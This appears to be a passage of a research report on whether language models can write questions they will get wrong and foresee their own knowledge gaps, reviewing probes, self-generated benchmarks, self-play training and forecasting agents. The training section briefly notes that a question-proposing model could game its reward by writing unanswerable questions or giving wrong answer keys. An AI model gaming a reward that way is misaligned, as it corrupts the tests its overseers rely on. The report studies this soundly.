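| **Low** | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| **Medium** | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| **High** | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The probe did better than the word classifier at every level, but much of what it predicted was already visible in the wording of the problem. Its predictions also got worse as the model reasoned more, probably because the activations come from before the reasoning starts and a longer chain of reasoning leaves more room for the outcome to change. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may remain in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

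The probes also predicted how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues had difficulty ratings for about 4,000 competition problems, based on secondary-school students' results. Probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen maths models ranked the problems by human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. The correlations were only 0.40 to 0.64 when the probes ranked the same problems by how often the model itself succeeded.

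The probe results don't contradict those of Xiao and colleagues. To show that a model has private information about its own failures, a probe on its activations would have to predict those failures better than a probe on another model's activations. The comparisons with word counts and question length don't test this, because another language model reading the same problem would pick up far more than word counts.

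Information in the activations also may not affect what the model writes. The reasoning models described earlier answered problems even when their activations carried signs that the problems were unsolvable. The probe learned what to look for from a long record of successes and failures, while a model that has only been asked for a list has no such record in its prompt.

### What to expect from a self-written list

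None of these experiments asked a model to write questions, so what they predict for a self-written list is again an inference.

A model's list of questions it cannot answer will probably favour gaps that are easy to recognise, such as recent events or missing information, and leave out many confident errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails 40 of 100 questions of similar difficulty. It recognises 20 of these failures and wrongly suspects 5 questions it can answer. If it nominates those 25 questions, its hit rate is 20/25, or 80%. It fails 20 of the other 75, or about 27%, so the lift is 3. That would be an impressive result for a self-generated probe, but if the model answers the other 20 failures with confidence, the list contains none of its confident errors.

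A second model should predict the first model's failures about as well as the first model does, or better if it knows more. A tester can check this by asking the second model to list questions the first can't answer, then comparing the hit rates of the two models' lists. If the second model's list does just as well, a high lift reflects a general sense of which questions are hard. The first model's list may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the model knows its own weaknesses.

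A model may also list questions that people find hard, because its activations reflect that kind of difficulty best. It might include competition problems that it would solve and leave out the question about the river in the small town.

A model that is poor at recognizing which questions it can't answer can still have a high hit rate. If told to write about small towns, it could fail most of its own questions, but it would fail other questions about small towns just as often, so the lift would be close to 1.

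## Asking a model to write questions it will get wrong

Ezra and colleagues asked language models for questions that the models themselves would get wrong, as a follow-up to three tests of whether a model can predict its own output. The 15 models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were new in 2025.

In the first test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In another session, it received a set of words and had to identify those from its list. The best model, o4-mini, classified 63% of the words correctly. The researchers give 50% as the score for guessing, but most of the words had not been on the lists, so answering no every time would have scored above 50%.

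The second test used about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some that models are supposed to refuse. Each model predicted whether it would answer, then received the request in a new session, and in a third session judged whether its response was an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions matched its later judgements only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering.

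### Ranking questions by difficulty

In the third test, the most relevant here, the researchers took 1,000 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam described earlier, and split them into 250 groups of four. Each model saw a group, answers included, and sorted the questions from easiest to hardest for itself. It also answered each question separately. A question the model got wrong counted as harder than any it got right, and between two questions with the same outcome, the harder was the one that took more tokens.

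The score is the share of question pairs that the model puts in the right order. Suppose a model predicts the order 1, 4, 2, 3, then answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly at increasing length and fails question 4. The right order was 1, 2, 3, 4, so the model has four of the six pairs right and scores 67%.

The larger models scored around 70% and the smaller ones around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ezra and colleagues compared four reasoning models with four similar models that don't reason before answering. The reasoning models answered more of the exam correctly (88.2% against 80.1%) but were no better at ordering the pairs (68.3% against 68.7%).

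A score of 70% sounds like some ability to foresee failure, but a rough calculation, which is not the researchers' own, suggests that it may show very little. If a model answers 88% of questions correctly and its failures are spread at random, then only

$$2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 \approx 21\%$$

of pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. The order of all the other pairs depends on length. A model that foresaw every one of its failures and guessed about length would score about 61%, which is worse than the reasoning models did. A model that predicted length perfectly and knew nothing about its failures would score about 90%. The measured scores could therefore come entirely from recognizing which questions need long answers.

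### Questions the models expected to fail

In the follow-up described earlier, each model wrote its question in multiple-choice form and supplied the answer and a reason. Ezra and colleagues report that nearly all the models wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. They give three examples:

- A small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin because of gaps or errors in its training data.
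- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant in the 2018 list from CODATA, a body that publishes recommended values for physical constants. Its reason was that the answer needs exact digits.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which of several common "berries" is not a true berry in botany. Its reason was that the everyday use of the word dominates its training data.

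The models answered these correctly when asked, and o4-mini behaved in the same way.

The second and third explanations are sensible, but they describe why language models or people in general might fail. The berry question is a well-known trick question, and people who write about trick questions usually give the answer too, so a model that has read a lot of trivia has probably seen the question and answer together. The multiple-choice format also helped, because picking the gravitational constant from a few options is much easier than recalling its digits.

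This evidence is thin. The paper reports it in one paragraph of its conclusions, with no table and no count of failed questions. If each of the 15 models wrote one question and all the answers were right, the hit rate could still be as high as about 18%, because $0.82^{15}$ is about 5%. The paper also has no comparison questions, so we can't calculate a lift. The larger models got about 12% to 20% of the MMLU questions wrong, so they would also have answered most of a random handful of exam questions correctly.

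The follow-up shows that these models didn't come up with obvious weak spots when asked once and without examples. Ezra and colleagues did not try other prompts, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

The instruction to supply the answer may explain questions like "What is the capital of France?" better than a lack of self-knowledge does. A model can't supply a correct answer it doesn't know, and if it can supply the answer in one session, it can probably do so in the next. The instruction therefore pushes the model towards subjects it knows. Ezra and colleagues remark that no model objected to the task on these grounds.

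### Questions that are easy to build and hard to solve

A model that objected to the task would have been wrong, because some questions are easy to write together with their answers but hard to answer afterwards.

Suppose someone multiplies the primes 1,009 and 7,919 to get 7,990,271, then asks which two primes have that product. A solver who hasn't seen the primes can try dividing by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. Since 1,009 is the 169th prime, this method takes 169 divisions, whereas writing the question took one multiplication.

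The difference grows very quickly with the size of the primes. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, while factoring the product by trying every prime of up to 100 digits could mean testing more than $10^{97}$ primes. Much better methods exist, but nobody has published one that is quick for large cases on an ordinary computer.

When the model writes the question, it has the answer only because it chose the primes. In a fresh session, it is given only their product and has no advantage over any other solver.

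Ezra and colleagues list several questions like this that none of the models proposed. One gives the product of two primes and asks for the seventh digit of each. If the multiple-choice options were the primes themselves, the solver could find the right one by dividing the product by each option. Asking for digits removes that shortcut, but a guess among four options would still be right a quarter of the time, so the hit rate couldn't go far above 75%.

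Another of their suggestions uses a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length and that nobody knows how to reverse quickly. The model picks a four-word phrase, gives its hash, and asks for the second word. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{16}$ possible phrases, so a computer testing a billion of them a second would need up to 116 days to find the right one.

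A model without a calculator might not build these questions correctly. It would have to find and multiply large primes, or compute the hash, one token at a time. A tester can check the prime question by multiplying the two factors.

Some of their other suggestions rely on information that only the first session has, such as asking what time it was when the model wrote the question, or shuffling a list and asking for the original order. Nobody else can answer these questions, however much work they do, so a tester should remove them along with the questions about future share prices.

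The prime question can be solved, but failing it shows a limit of computation rather than a gap in knowledge. The solver knows what a prime is and how to divide, and needs only more steps or a faster method to answer the question about 7,990,271. The question about the river in a small town does test knowledge, because no amount of arithmetic will produce the river's name. As with small towns, a hit rate close to 100% on prime questions could still mean a lift of 1, because the model would fail questions about other products of equally large primes just as often.

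A factoring question can still show whether the model admits it can't find the factors or makes up two numbers. If it makes them up, anyone can expose the error by multiplying them.

### Hard problems from easy parts

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, started from the same difficulty. If a model writes a hard problem and then works out the solution, they argue, the problem is by definition one that the model can solve. Their method, CHASE, begins with a small problem and its answer and adds to it. For school mathematics it works like this:

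1. The program takes a problem from an existing collection. Its answer might be that Jack has 4 pens.
2. GPT-4o-mini writes a continuation that relies on this answer without stating it. Jill has three times as many pens as Jack, so the new answer is 12.
3. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, solve the new step. If either one gets a different answer, the program discards the step and tries again.
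4. The program joins the parts, keeps only the last question, and repeats the process until the chain has between two and eight steps.

The models that check the work handle one easy step at a time, while the model taking the test has to complete the whole chain. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will solve only $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of the eight-step problems.

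Patel and colleagues built two other sets on the same principle. In one, GPT-4o writes a question whose answer has several points, then spreads those points across long documents padded with similar but irrelevant material. In the other, the model under test must write a function that calls at least four existing functions, which the program hides among 100 irrelevant ones.

Of the 15 models from 2024 that they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, with 63% on the document questions, 65% on mathematics and 38% on code. GPT-4o solved only 55% of the document questions it had written, and GPT-4o-mini solved only 48% of the mathematics problems it had helped to build. That gives GPT-4o-mini a hit rate, in this report's terms, of 52% on questions with checked answers, although nobody had asked it to predict what it would get wrong.

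Some of that hit rate comes from selection. Patel and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on the finished mathematics problems and threw out about three quarters of the ones it solved. They don't report its score before this step, but it can be estimated. If it solved a share $p$ of the original problems, and would solve the same ones again, then

$$\frac{0.25\,p}{0.25\,p + (1-p)} = 0.484,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.79$. On this estimate, building the problems step by step produced a hit rate of about 21%, and testing the model and discarding its successes raised that to 52%.

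The researchers discarded the same proportions of problems whether they used CHASE or simply asked a model for difficult problems, so the selection doesn't explain why CHASE did better. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of three models solved.

| Model | Documents, asked directly | Documents, CHASE | Mathematics, asked directly | Mathematics, CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 81 | 63.2 | 85.7 | 65.4 |
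| **GPT-4o** | 78 | 55.3 | 88.9 | 59.8 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 73 | 36.1 | 82.5 | 64.2 |

The problems from direct prompting were easier, and many were faulty. The researchers read 100 of the mathematics problems and found errors in 34, such as vague wording or a wrong answer. A tester who trusted those answers would have counted some correct responses as failures. CHASE problems also have faults, since Patel and colleagues did not check each one by hand.

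CHASE problems are hard because they are long. The solver loses track of a chain of steps or misses a detail in a long text. The method can't find a fact the solver doesn't know, because the problem contains everything the solver needs apart from ordinary skills, and two other models have already solved each arithmetic step.

### Letting a program find the answer

A model can write a question without knowing the answer if there is another way to get the answer. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models from 2024 and 2025 wrote short pieces of code and asked each other what the code would output. Running the code gave the correct answer.

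The tournament had 50 rounds. In each round, every model could set one question, and all six models, including the one that wrote it, tried to answer it. The model that set the question also supplied nine wrong options. On each attempt, a model was given the correct output and three of the wrong options in random order. Attempts continued until the estimate of the model's success rate was stable to within 0.05, which takes about 100 attempts for a question a model gets right half the time. A program rejected questions too similar to ones the same model had already set.

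The prompt offered points for valid questions and for correct answers, including a model's answers to its own questions, so a model would miss points by writing a question it couldn't answer. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash still began with questions that were too hard for them. The other three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, began with questions that were too easy for them. Most of the models moved towards a better level of difficulty as the prompts showed them data from earlier rounds. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't, and it never wrote a question during the tournament that it could answer more than 55% of the time.

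These results support the suspicion about the capital of France. When models did not have to supply an answer, they did write questions they got wrong. But they were trying to write questions they could answer, so their failures are little evidence of self-knowledge.

Gould and colleagues also report that models can write questions that favour themselves. After removing the questions that each model had written but then answered wrongly, they found that four of the six models did best, relative to the others, on their own questions. The filter must account for some of this, because removing the questions a model got wrong raises its score on the set.

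The comparison between models is more useful to a tester. Questions from the four weaker models were enough to rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, which had not helped write them. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked lower overall, was right every time. So a weaker model can write a question that exposes a specific failure in a stronger one.

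A question counts as hard in SKATE when a model can't trace the code without running it. Gould and colleagues point out that a model that can run code would solve all of these questions easily, so the models again fail mostly for lack of computation. They show that many tasks can take this form, including counting letters and playing chess. A question about the small town's river can't, because a program that printed the river's name would have to contain it. Gould and colleagues also concede that all six models might share a blind spot, in which case perhaps none of them would write a question that reveals it.

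### Questions meant to stump another model

In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested models with a game borrowed from the television series *Squid Game* and based mainly on factual questions. They ran 52 models through six knockout rounds 20 times. On average, fewer than ten models reached the fourth round, called Marbles, and most of these were strong models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

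In Marbles, two models start with ten chips each and play for up to 20 turns. One model tries to write a question the other will get wrong, and supplies a reference answer. The writer wins a chip from the other model if that model's answer doesn't match the reference, and loses one if it does. The writer sees the result of each turn and can change its approach.

Almost all the models were better at answering than at stumping their opponents. Chen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to challenge the best models when they devise questions freely. The questions also mostly tested knowledge, which fits the examples of the berries and the gravitational constant. When a model has to write a hard question together with its answer, it seems to pick an obscure-sounding fact that other strong models have often learned too.

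The writer wins when it can answer a question its opponent can't, so the game doesn't reward it for finding gaps in its own knowledge. The writer's answer is also the reference for marking, so an opponent that answers correctly loses a chip if the writer is wrong. If both models give the same wrong answer, the opponent is marked correct, so the game can't detect confident errors that the models share. Chen and colleagues don't say how often either case occurred.

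### Finding where an answer flips

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided the problem of the answer key by asking models about their own decisions. A model first judged, for example, whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then asked it to change the person's details so that its verdict would flip, and gave the changed details to the same model in a fresh session. The change was valid if the verdict flipped, and minimal if no smaller change would have flipped it.

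To know what the smallest change was, they used sets of cases that cover every possible combination. The income set has 80 ages and 24 levels of education, which makes 1,920 people. Two similar sets covered house prices and heart disease. With a verdict on every case, the researchers could see exactly where a model's answers changed, and measure how far a valid edit overshot:

$$\text{excess} = d(\text{original}, \text{edit}) - d(\text{original}, \text{nearest flip}).$$

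The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. It is an average over the features, with each numerical change expressed as a fraction of that feature's possible range. Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old earns less than $50,000, and the nearest flip is at age 34. Ages run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. With two features and only age changing, the nearest flip is at a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4/79 \approx 0.025$. If the model proposes age 40, its edit has a distance of 0.063, which exceeds that of the nearest flip by 0.038. This difference is the excess.

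The seven models, all from 2024 and 2025, could easily flip their verdicts when allowed to make large changes. OpenAI's o3 did so every time, but overshot by 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house in the set 46% of the time.

The researchers then told the models to make the smallest change that would work. On the income set, the share of valid changes fell from 97% to 36% on average, because the models now changed too little. The models found the exact minimum 15% of the time across all sets.

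Mayne and colleagues checked other explanations for this, including that the models could not compare distances and that their verdicts were too unstable to predict. However, o3 compared distances without a mistake in 1,000 trials, and when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. They also read 30 samples of the reasoning that a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote before it answered. The reasoning never included a prediction of the model's own verdict on the changed case, and often described the verdict as if another model would give it. Telling the model to predict its own verdicts step by step raised the share of valid changes on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

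Applying this to self-written questions is an inference, since a flipped verdict isn't necessarily an error. A model may change its verdict at exactly the right age. But to write a question just beyond what it can answer, a model also has to predict what it will say in a fresh session. It can succeed at either task with an extreme choice, such as making the largest possible change to a house or asking for the factors of a 200-digit number, but this requires hardly any knowledge of where the limit lies.

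### Training a model to write hard questions

Mayne and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would behave in another context. Self-play, a newer kind of training, does reward a model for writing questions at the right level for a particular solver. One role proposes problems and another solves them, and the proposer's reward depends on how the solver does.

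In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model proposes coding tasks that should "maximize learnability" and also solves them, and running the code checks the answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to questions that need a search engine. Its proposer and solver start as copies of the same model. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for simple questions, so it moves on to harder ones. According to *LongZero* (2026), another system, R-Zero, relies on a challenger and a solver that develop together.

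Questions near the solver's limit are valuable because the solver learns only when some of its attempts at a question succeed and others fail. In Dr. Zero, the solver tries each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the average for that question. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than average, so there are none to strengthen.

A simplified reward shows the consequence, although these systems may not use this exact formula. Let $p$ be the solver's chance of answering a question correctly, and suppose the proposer's reward is $p(1-p)$. The reward is highest, at 0.25, when the solver gets the question right half the time. It falls to 0.09 when the solver is right 90% or 10% of the time, and to zero when the solver is always right or never right.

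Many confident errors fall at the bottom of that scale, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A proposer trained with such a reward would learn to avoid the solver's most consistent mistakes and collect questions that the solver answers inconsistently. It could reach a hit rate of around 50%, and perhaps a high lift too, because it has a long record of the solver's results.

A tester who wanted confident errors would have to reward the proposer for questions that the solver gets wrong every time. That reward is risky without external ground truth, such as the output of a program, because the proposer could earn it most easily by writing questions that have no answer or by attaching wrong answers to easy questions.

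## Asking a model what it would want to know about an unfamiliar topic

Another way to run a self-generated probe is to name a subject and ask the model what someone should find out about it. The model doesn't have to supply an answer, so the tester can leave out the instruction that may have led to "What is the capital of France?" But the tester can no longer use the simple test of whether the model gets its own question wrong. A good question here leads to something worth knowing that nobody had thought to ask about, which is much harder to score.

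### Pretending to meet a statement for the first time

*What Would You Ask When You First Saw a^2+b^2=c^2?* (Javaji and Zhu, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for such prompts. Javaji and Zhu show a model a statement, such as "Matter is composed of atoms", tell it to imagine being a human who has never come across it, and ask for the five questions that would come to mind. The benchmark has 1,101 true statements from physics, chemistry and mathematics, 300 general ones about everyday life, and 587 deliberately false ones, such as "The sum of 5 and 6 is 55".

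Three models score each set of five questions from 1 to 5 on three measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads their scores and explanations and gives a final score.

- **Relevance:** whether the questions deal with what is in the statement.
- **Coherence:** whether they follow on from one another in a way that would help a beginner.
- **Diversity:** how many sides of the topic they cover.

Javaji and Zhu tested eight models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. Their results table has 39 comparisons, one for each combination of measure and statement group. GPT-4 came first in 17 of them and Mistral 8x7B in 15, although Mistral was also one of the three judges. Phi-2, a very small model even then, came first in four.

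The scores respond to question quality. When the researchers had GPT-4 spoil some of the questions on purpose, the relevance score fell from 4.8 to as low as 1.0. Graduate students also rated about 1,000 of the sets, and their agreement with Claude's scores had a kappa between 0.55 and 0.66. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

So the benchmark can measure whether a list would suit a beginner, but not which questions a model would generate if it really were one, because the model was trained on many texts about Pythagoras's theorem and is only imitating a beginner. The imitation sometimes fails. One Llama model was told that it had no previous knowledge of the statement "Organic chemistry focuses on compounds containing carbon", but its questions included how saturated and unsaturated hydrocarbons differ and what functional groups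 do. Neither term is in the statement, and a person who had never heard of organic chemistry couldn't have asked about them. Claude still gave the list 4.5 out of 5 for relevance, while the human raters gave it 3.

Other questions were more like a beginner's. Given a sentence about zeolites, a group of porous minerals, most of the models asked what zeolites are, and several asked what "microporous" or "aluminosilicate" means. A real beginner could ask these questions, much as Miyake and Norman's novices could ask about whatever they had just read, but so could a program that puts "What is" in front of every noun.

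The false statements have the opposite problem, because a reader must know how to add to doubt that 5 and 6 make 55. GPT-4, Mistral and the largest Llama model challenged about 250 of some 600 such statements, and the weakest models challenged 100 to 150. Javaji and Zhu expected a model that draws on prior knowledge to raise doubts. But a model that played the beginner perfectly would accept the false sum, so a high rate of challenges shows that a model is reading critically but playing the beginner poorly.

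The scoring may even penalise unconceived questions. The instructions tell judges to favour the immediate content of the statement over "peripheral or advanced topics". If a statement is about subletting a flat, a question about whether the lease allows it could lose marks because the statement didn't mention the lease.

### Questions that models ask of their own accord

Models might also raise useful questions in ordinary conversation, without a prompt that tells them to. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, looked for such questions in four public collections of conversations. They use "curiosity" for a kind of observable behaviour and make no claim about a model's inner state. Their taxonomy has six types of curiosity question:

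| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| **Information gap** | What problem does it solve? |
| **Cause** | Why did this happen? |
| **Broadening** | What else might explain this? |
| **Reflection** | What assumptions are you making? |
| **Perspective** | How might they interpret this? |
| **Counterfactual** | What if the context changed? |

Questions that only help a task or conversation along, such as "What format should I use?" and "Would you like me to continue?", go into a separate group. So do intrusive questions about private matters and leading questions.

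GPT-5-mini sorted the questions. Depending on the collection, 17% to 28% of them counted as curious, and most of those belonged to the first three types. These are shares of the questions asked, so they don't measure how often a model asks a question.

Human annotators checked a sample of 300 and agreed with GPT-5-mini 92% of the time on whether a question was curious (kappa 0.82). They agreed with one another 80% of the time on the 20 examples that all of them labelled. The model therefore seems to apply the category about as consistently as people do, though 20 examples are too few to be sure.

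The study is new, but it includes many older conversations, with models such as GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, and in one of the four collections people wrote the assistant's replies. Borah and colleagues filtered out questions that the user had requested, which would have removed the kind of list a tester asks for. A model can also ask "What assumptions are you making?" to get the user thinking, as a tutor would, without lacking any information. So the low share suggests that these models seldom volunteered such questions, but it doesn't predict what they would write on request.

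Users may not want many curiosity questions. In a separate study, 50 people compared a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question and a curiosity question. They usually preferred the direct answer, but they more often picked the curiosity question as the one that would keep them thinking about the topic. The researchers counted a question as useful if it did this, the rater thought a follow-up was appropriate, and the question wasn't annoying or unsafe. By the raters' combined votes, 18 of the curiosity questions were useful, 39 were not, and 36 were too close to call.

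### Comparing a first answer with a fuller one

Neither of these studies has a list of what the questions should have uncovered. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2025) create one in *Bridging Information Gaps with Comprehensive Answers*. They start with a question and an existing answer, such as "How do clouds form?" and "Water vapour cools", and have a model write a better answer.

1. GPT-4 answers the question again from several angles, such as the technical, the ethical and the practical, and merges the results into one full answer. This might add that the vapour condenses around dust particles.
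2. GPT-4 lists what the full answer covers and the first answer doesn't.
3. It writes questions about those gaps, such as what part the particles play. The full answer must be able to settle each question, and the first answer must not.

This produced about 11 questions per answer. Liu and colleagues then used these questions to train a much smaller model to write follow-up questions. People rated how much new information the smaller model's questions would bring out, and the average was 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. The same model averaged 0.78 when it was trained on questions written by Reddit users.

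This method is useful to a tester because it finds things a model knows but leaves out. In the subletting example, a fuller answer that included the legal angle would probably mention the lease, which the ordinary reply left out, and comparing the two would produce a question about it. This use of the method is an inference, because the first answers in the study came from people on a Reddit forum, so the gaps it found were in people's answers rather than a model's.

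The method can't find anything that the fuller answer also omits. Liu and colleagues build this limit into an automatic score, which counts a question as informative only if the first answer can't settle it and the fuller one can. One of their trained models, asked to follow up an explanation of heuristics (mental shortcuts), wrote "What role does the hippocampus play in heuristic formation?" The fuller answer doesn't mention the brain, so under this rule the question should count as uninformative. That may be correct, but the rule would treat a real discovery the same way, since by definition it wouldn't be in the fuller answer either.

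Human ratings only weakly supported the automatic score. People gave an average of 1.29 to questions it classed as informative and 1.07 to the others.

### Removing one needed fact

A tester who removes a fact from a problem can be certain of what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) does this with puzzles. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. The puzzle doesn't give the number she started with, so the right response is to ask for it.

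Each puzzle consists of rules $C$ that link a set of quantities, the known values $A$ of some of them, and a target $y$. What is known doesn't settle the target, but the value of one more quantity $x$ would:

$$C \wedge A \not\Rightarrow \text{Known}(y), \qquad C \wedge A \wedge \text{Known}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Known}(y).$$

In Janet's case, $x$ is the number of eggs at the start. The model gets a list of possible questions and has to pick one that asks for such an $x$.

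Li, Kim and Wang tested models between June 2024 and March 2025. The best scores were above 90% on school mathematics, where few quantities could be missing, but much lower on two harder sets. OpenAI's o1-preview picked a right question for 50% of the logic puzzles, which give rules about an invented person called Alice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did so for 47% of the puzzles about stacking blocks. On the block puzzles, the models also tended not to choose "not sure" when they had that option.

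A model that can use a fact doesn't always notice when that fact is missing. To test whether the models could solve the puzzles at all, the researchers put a missing fact back and asked for the solution. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found a valid plan for at least one completed version of 4,273 of the 7,500 block puzzles, but on those same puzzles it picked a right question only 54% of the time.

The same check is much weaker for the logic puzzles. Their solutions are "true" or "false", and a puzzle can have several completed versions, so a model that guesses will often get at least one right. Gemma 2 2B, a tiny model, passed the check on 1,101 of the 1,150 logic puzzles but then picked a correct question for about one in a thousand.

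*QuestBench* is limited as a test for unconceived questions because the model chooses from a list, so someone else has already raised the question. The logic puzzles offer 38 options on average, which makes choosing hard, but the model still doesn't have to think of the question itself. The rules of these puzzles also mention every quantity that could matter, which is why a simple search program that worked backwards from the target found a right question for 99.8% of them. For a topic such as subletting a flat, nobody can give the model a complete list of what matters.

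### Asking how a forecast could be wrong

Forecasters never have all the relevant facts, so they need to consider what they have missed. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared how much different AI forecasters do this. The researchers work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, which are models that search for and read web pages before giving a probability.

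The questions dated from October 2025 and had answers by the end of that year. The agents could only search a store of pages saved at the time, and each gave a short written rationale with its forecast. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the rationales for 1,367 questions and ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent each was in them. Three of these habits concern what the forecaster might be missing, and the table shows how often each of them ranked in the top three.

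| | FutureSearch's agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How the forecast could turn out wrong** | 37.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| **How others would read the evidence** | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| **Surprises outside any trend** | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| **Brier score** | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.141 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

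In *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, a blog post about the results, Schwarz (2026) adds up the percentages for the three habits and gets 61% for FutureSearch's agent and 15% for Claude Opus 4.6. A rationale with two of the habits in its top three counts twice, so these sums can overstate the share of rationales with at least one. For FutureSearch's agent, that share could be anywhere from 38% to 61%.

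The difference is large, but some of it comes from how the comparison works. FutureSearch designed the structure of its own agent's rationales, which include a section headed "Strongest Arguments for No". The other agents had a plain prompt for a brief rationale, with no advice on forecasting. The rater was one of the models being rated, though it didn't obviously favour its own rationales.

The ranking also has room for only three habits per rationale, so each one included leaves less room for the others. Searching for information was in the top three in 94% of Claude Opus 4.6's rationales, compared with 38% for FutureSearch's agent. If an agent wrote a page about its research and one sentence about how it might be wrong, that sentence could easily miss the top three. So the figures measure emphasis, and an agent with a low figure for asking how it might be wrong may still have asked quite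 often.

Schwarz says he doesn't know whether the habits caused the better forecasts. Other causes are possible, because FutureSearch also lists averaging repeated runs and correcting past miscalibration as ways to improve accuracy. Averaging the forecasts of four agents gave a Brier score of 0.125, which closes nearly half the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and FutureSearch's agent without any agent questioning itself more.

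### Finding the user's gaps

Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a set of tips for people who write software with the model, recommends a technique that sounds like a self-generated probe. The user describes the task, says how little they know about it, and asks the model for a "blind spot pass" to find their "unknown unknowns". In one example, the user has to colour-grade a video but doesn't know what colour grading is.

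But these are gaps in the user's knowledge, and the method relies on the model not having the same ones, much as the family doctor in the earlier example relied on the specialist.

The guide reports no measurements, so we can't tell from it how often a blind spot pass misses something important. Users will struggle to notice these omissions, because someone who has never thought about leases won't realize that the model left the lease off the list.

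### A test with truly unfamiliar material

A better test would use something the model really doesn't know and a record of what there was to find out about it. The design below is an unpublished proposal that combines parts of the methods above.

The material could be documents newer than the model's training data. Forecasting benchmarks already use recent events. *FutureSim* (2026) has 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of the models it tests, and *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) has 287 questions in fields from finance to weather. Both test whether an agent can predict what will happen, but not what it would ask. Such material also stops being new as later models are trained on it. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, seemed to have information about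 their questions that nobody had in October 2025.

Invented material, such as a made-up animal or institution, stays unfamiliar to models until someone publishes it, but its inventor has to think of all the facts. Before anyone had discovered blood groups, for example, nobody would have given them to an imaginary animal. New documents can contain facts that surprise the tester too, so it makes sense to use both kinds of material.

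Suppose the document sets out a new subsidy for heat pumps.

1. Someone breaks the document into separate facts, say 20, and marks those an applicant most needs to know.
2. In fresh sessions, without the document or a search tool, the model answers a direct question about each fact. The tester drops any fact that it gets right, because the model already knows it or can guess it.
3. In another fresh session, the model reads only the title and opening sentence, then writes ten questions.
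4. Two people who don't know where the questions came from match them to the remaining facts. A question reaches a fact if the opening sentence doesn't answer it and the document answers it with that fact.

The last step borrows the scoring rule of Liu and colleagues but replaces the model's fuller answer with a real document. Each question should count for one fact at most, or "What are the rules?" would reach all of them. The score is then

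$$\text{reach} = \frac{\text{number of different facts reached}}{\text{number of facts withheld}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 facts remain after step 2 and the model's ten questions reach 6 of them, or 37.5%. This looks respectable because ten questions could reach at most 62.5%, but the tester should also score a stock list of questions that would suit any subsidy, such as who can apply, how much it pays and when it ends. If the stock list reaches 5 facts, the model's questions reach only one more.

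The most interesting facts may be those that neither list covers. For example, applicants might lose the subsidy if the installer starts work before the application is approved. If the model never asks about this in 100 sessions, the question is unconceived for that prompt, and the tester can use the document to prove that it mattered. A single list of ten could miss it by chance. Extra sessions reduce that risk less than one might hope, because models tend to write much the same things each time.

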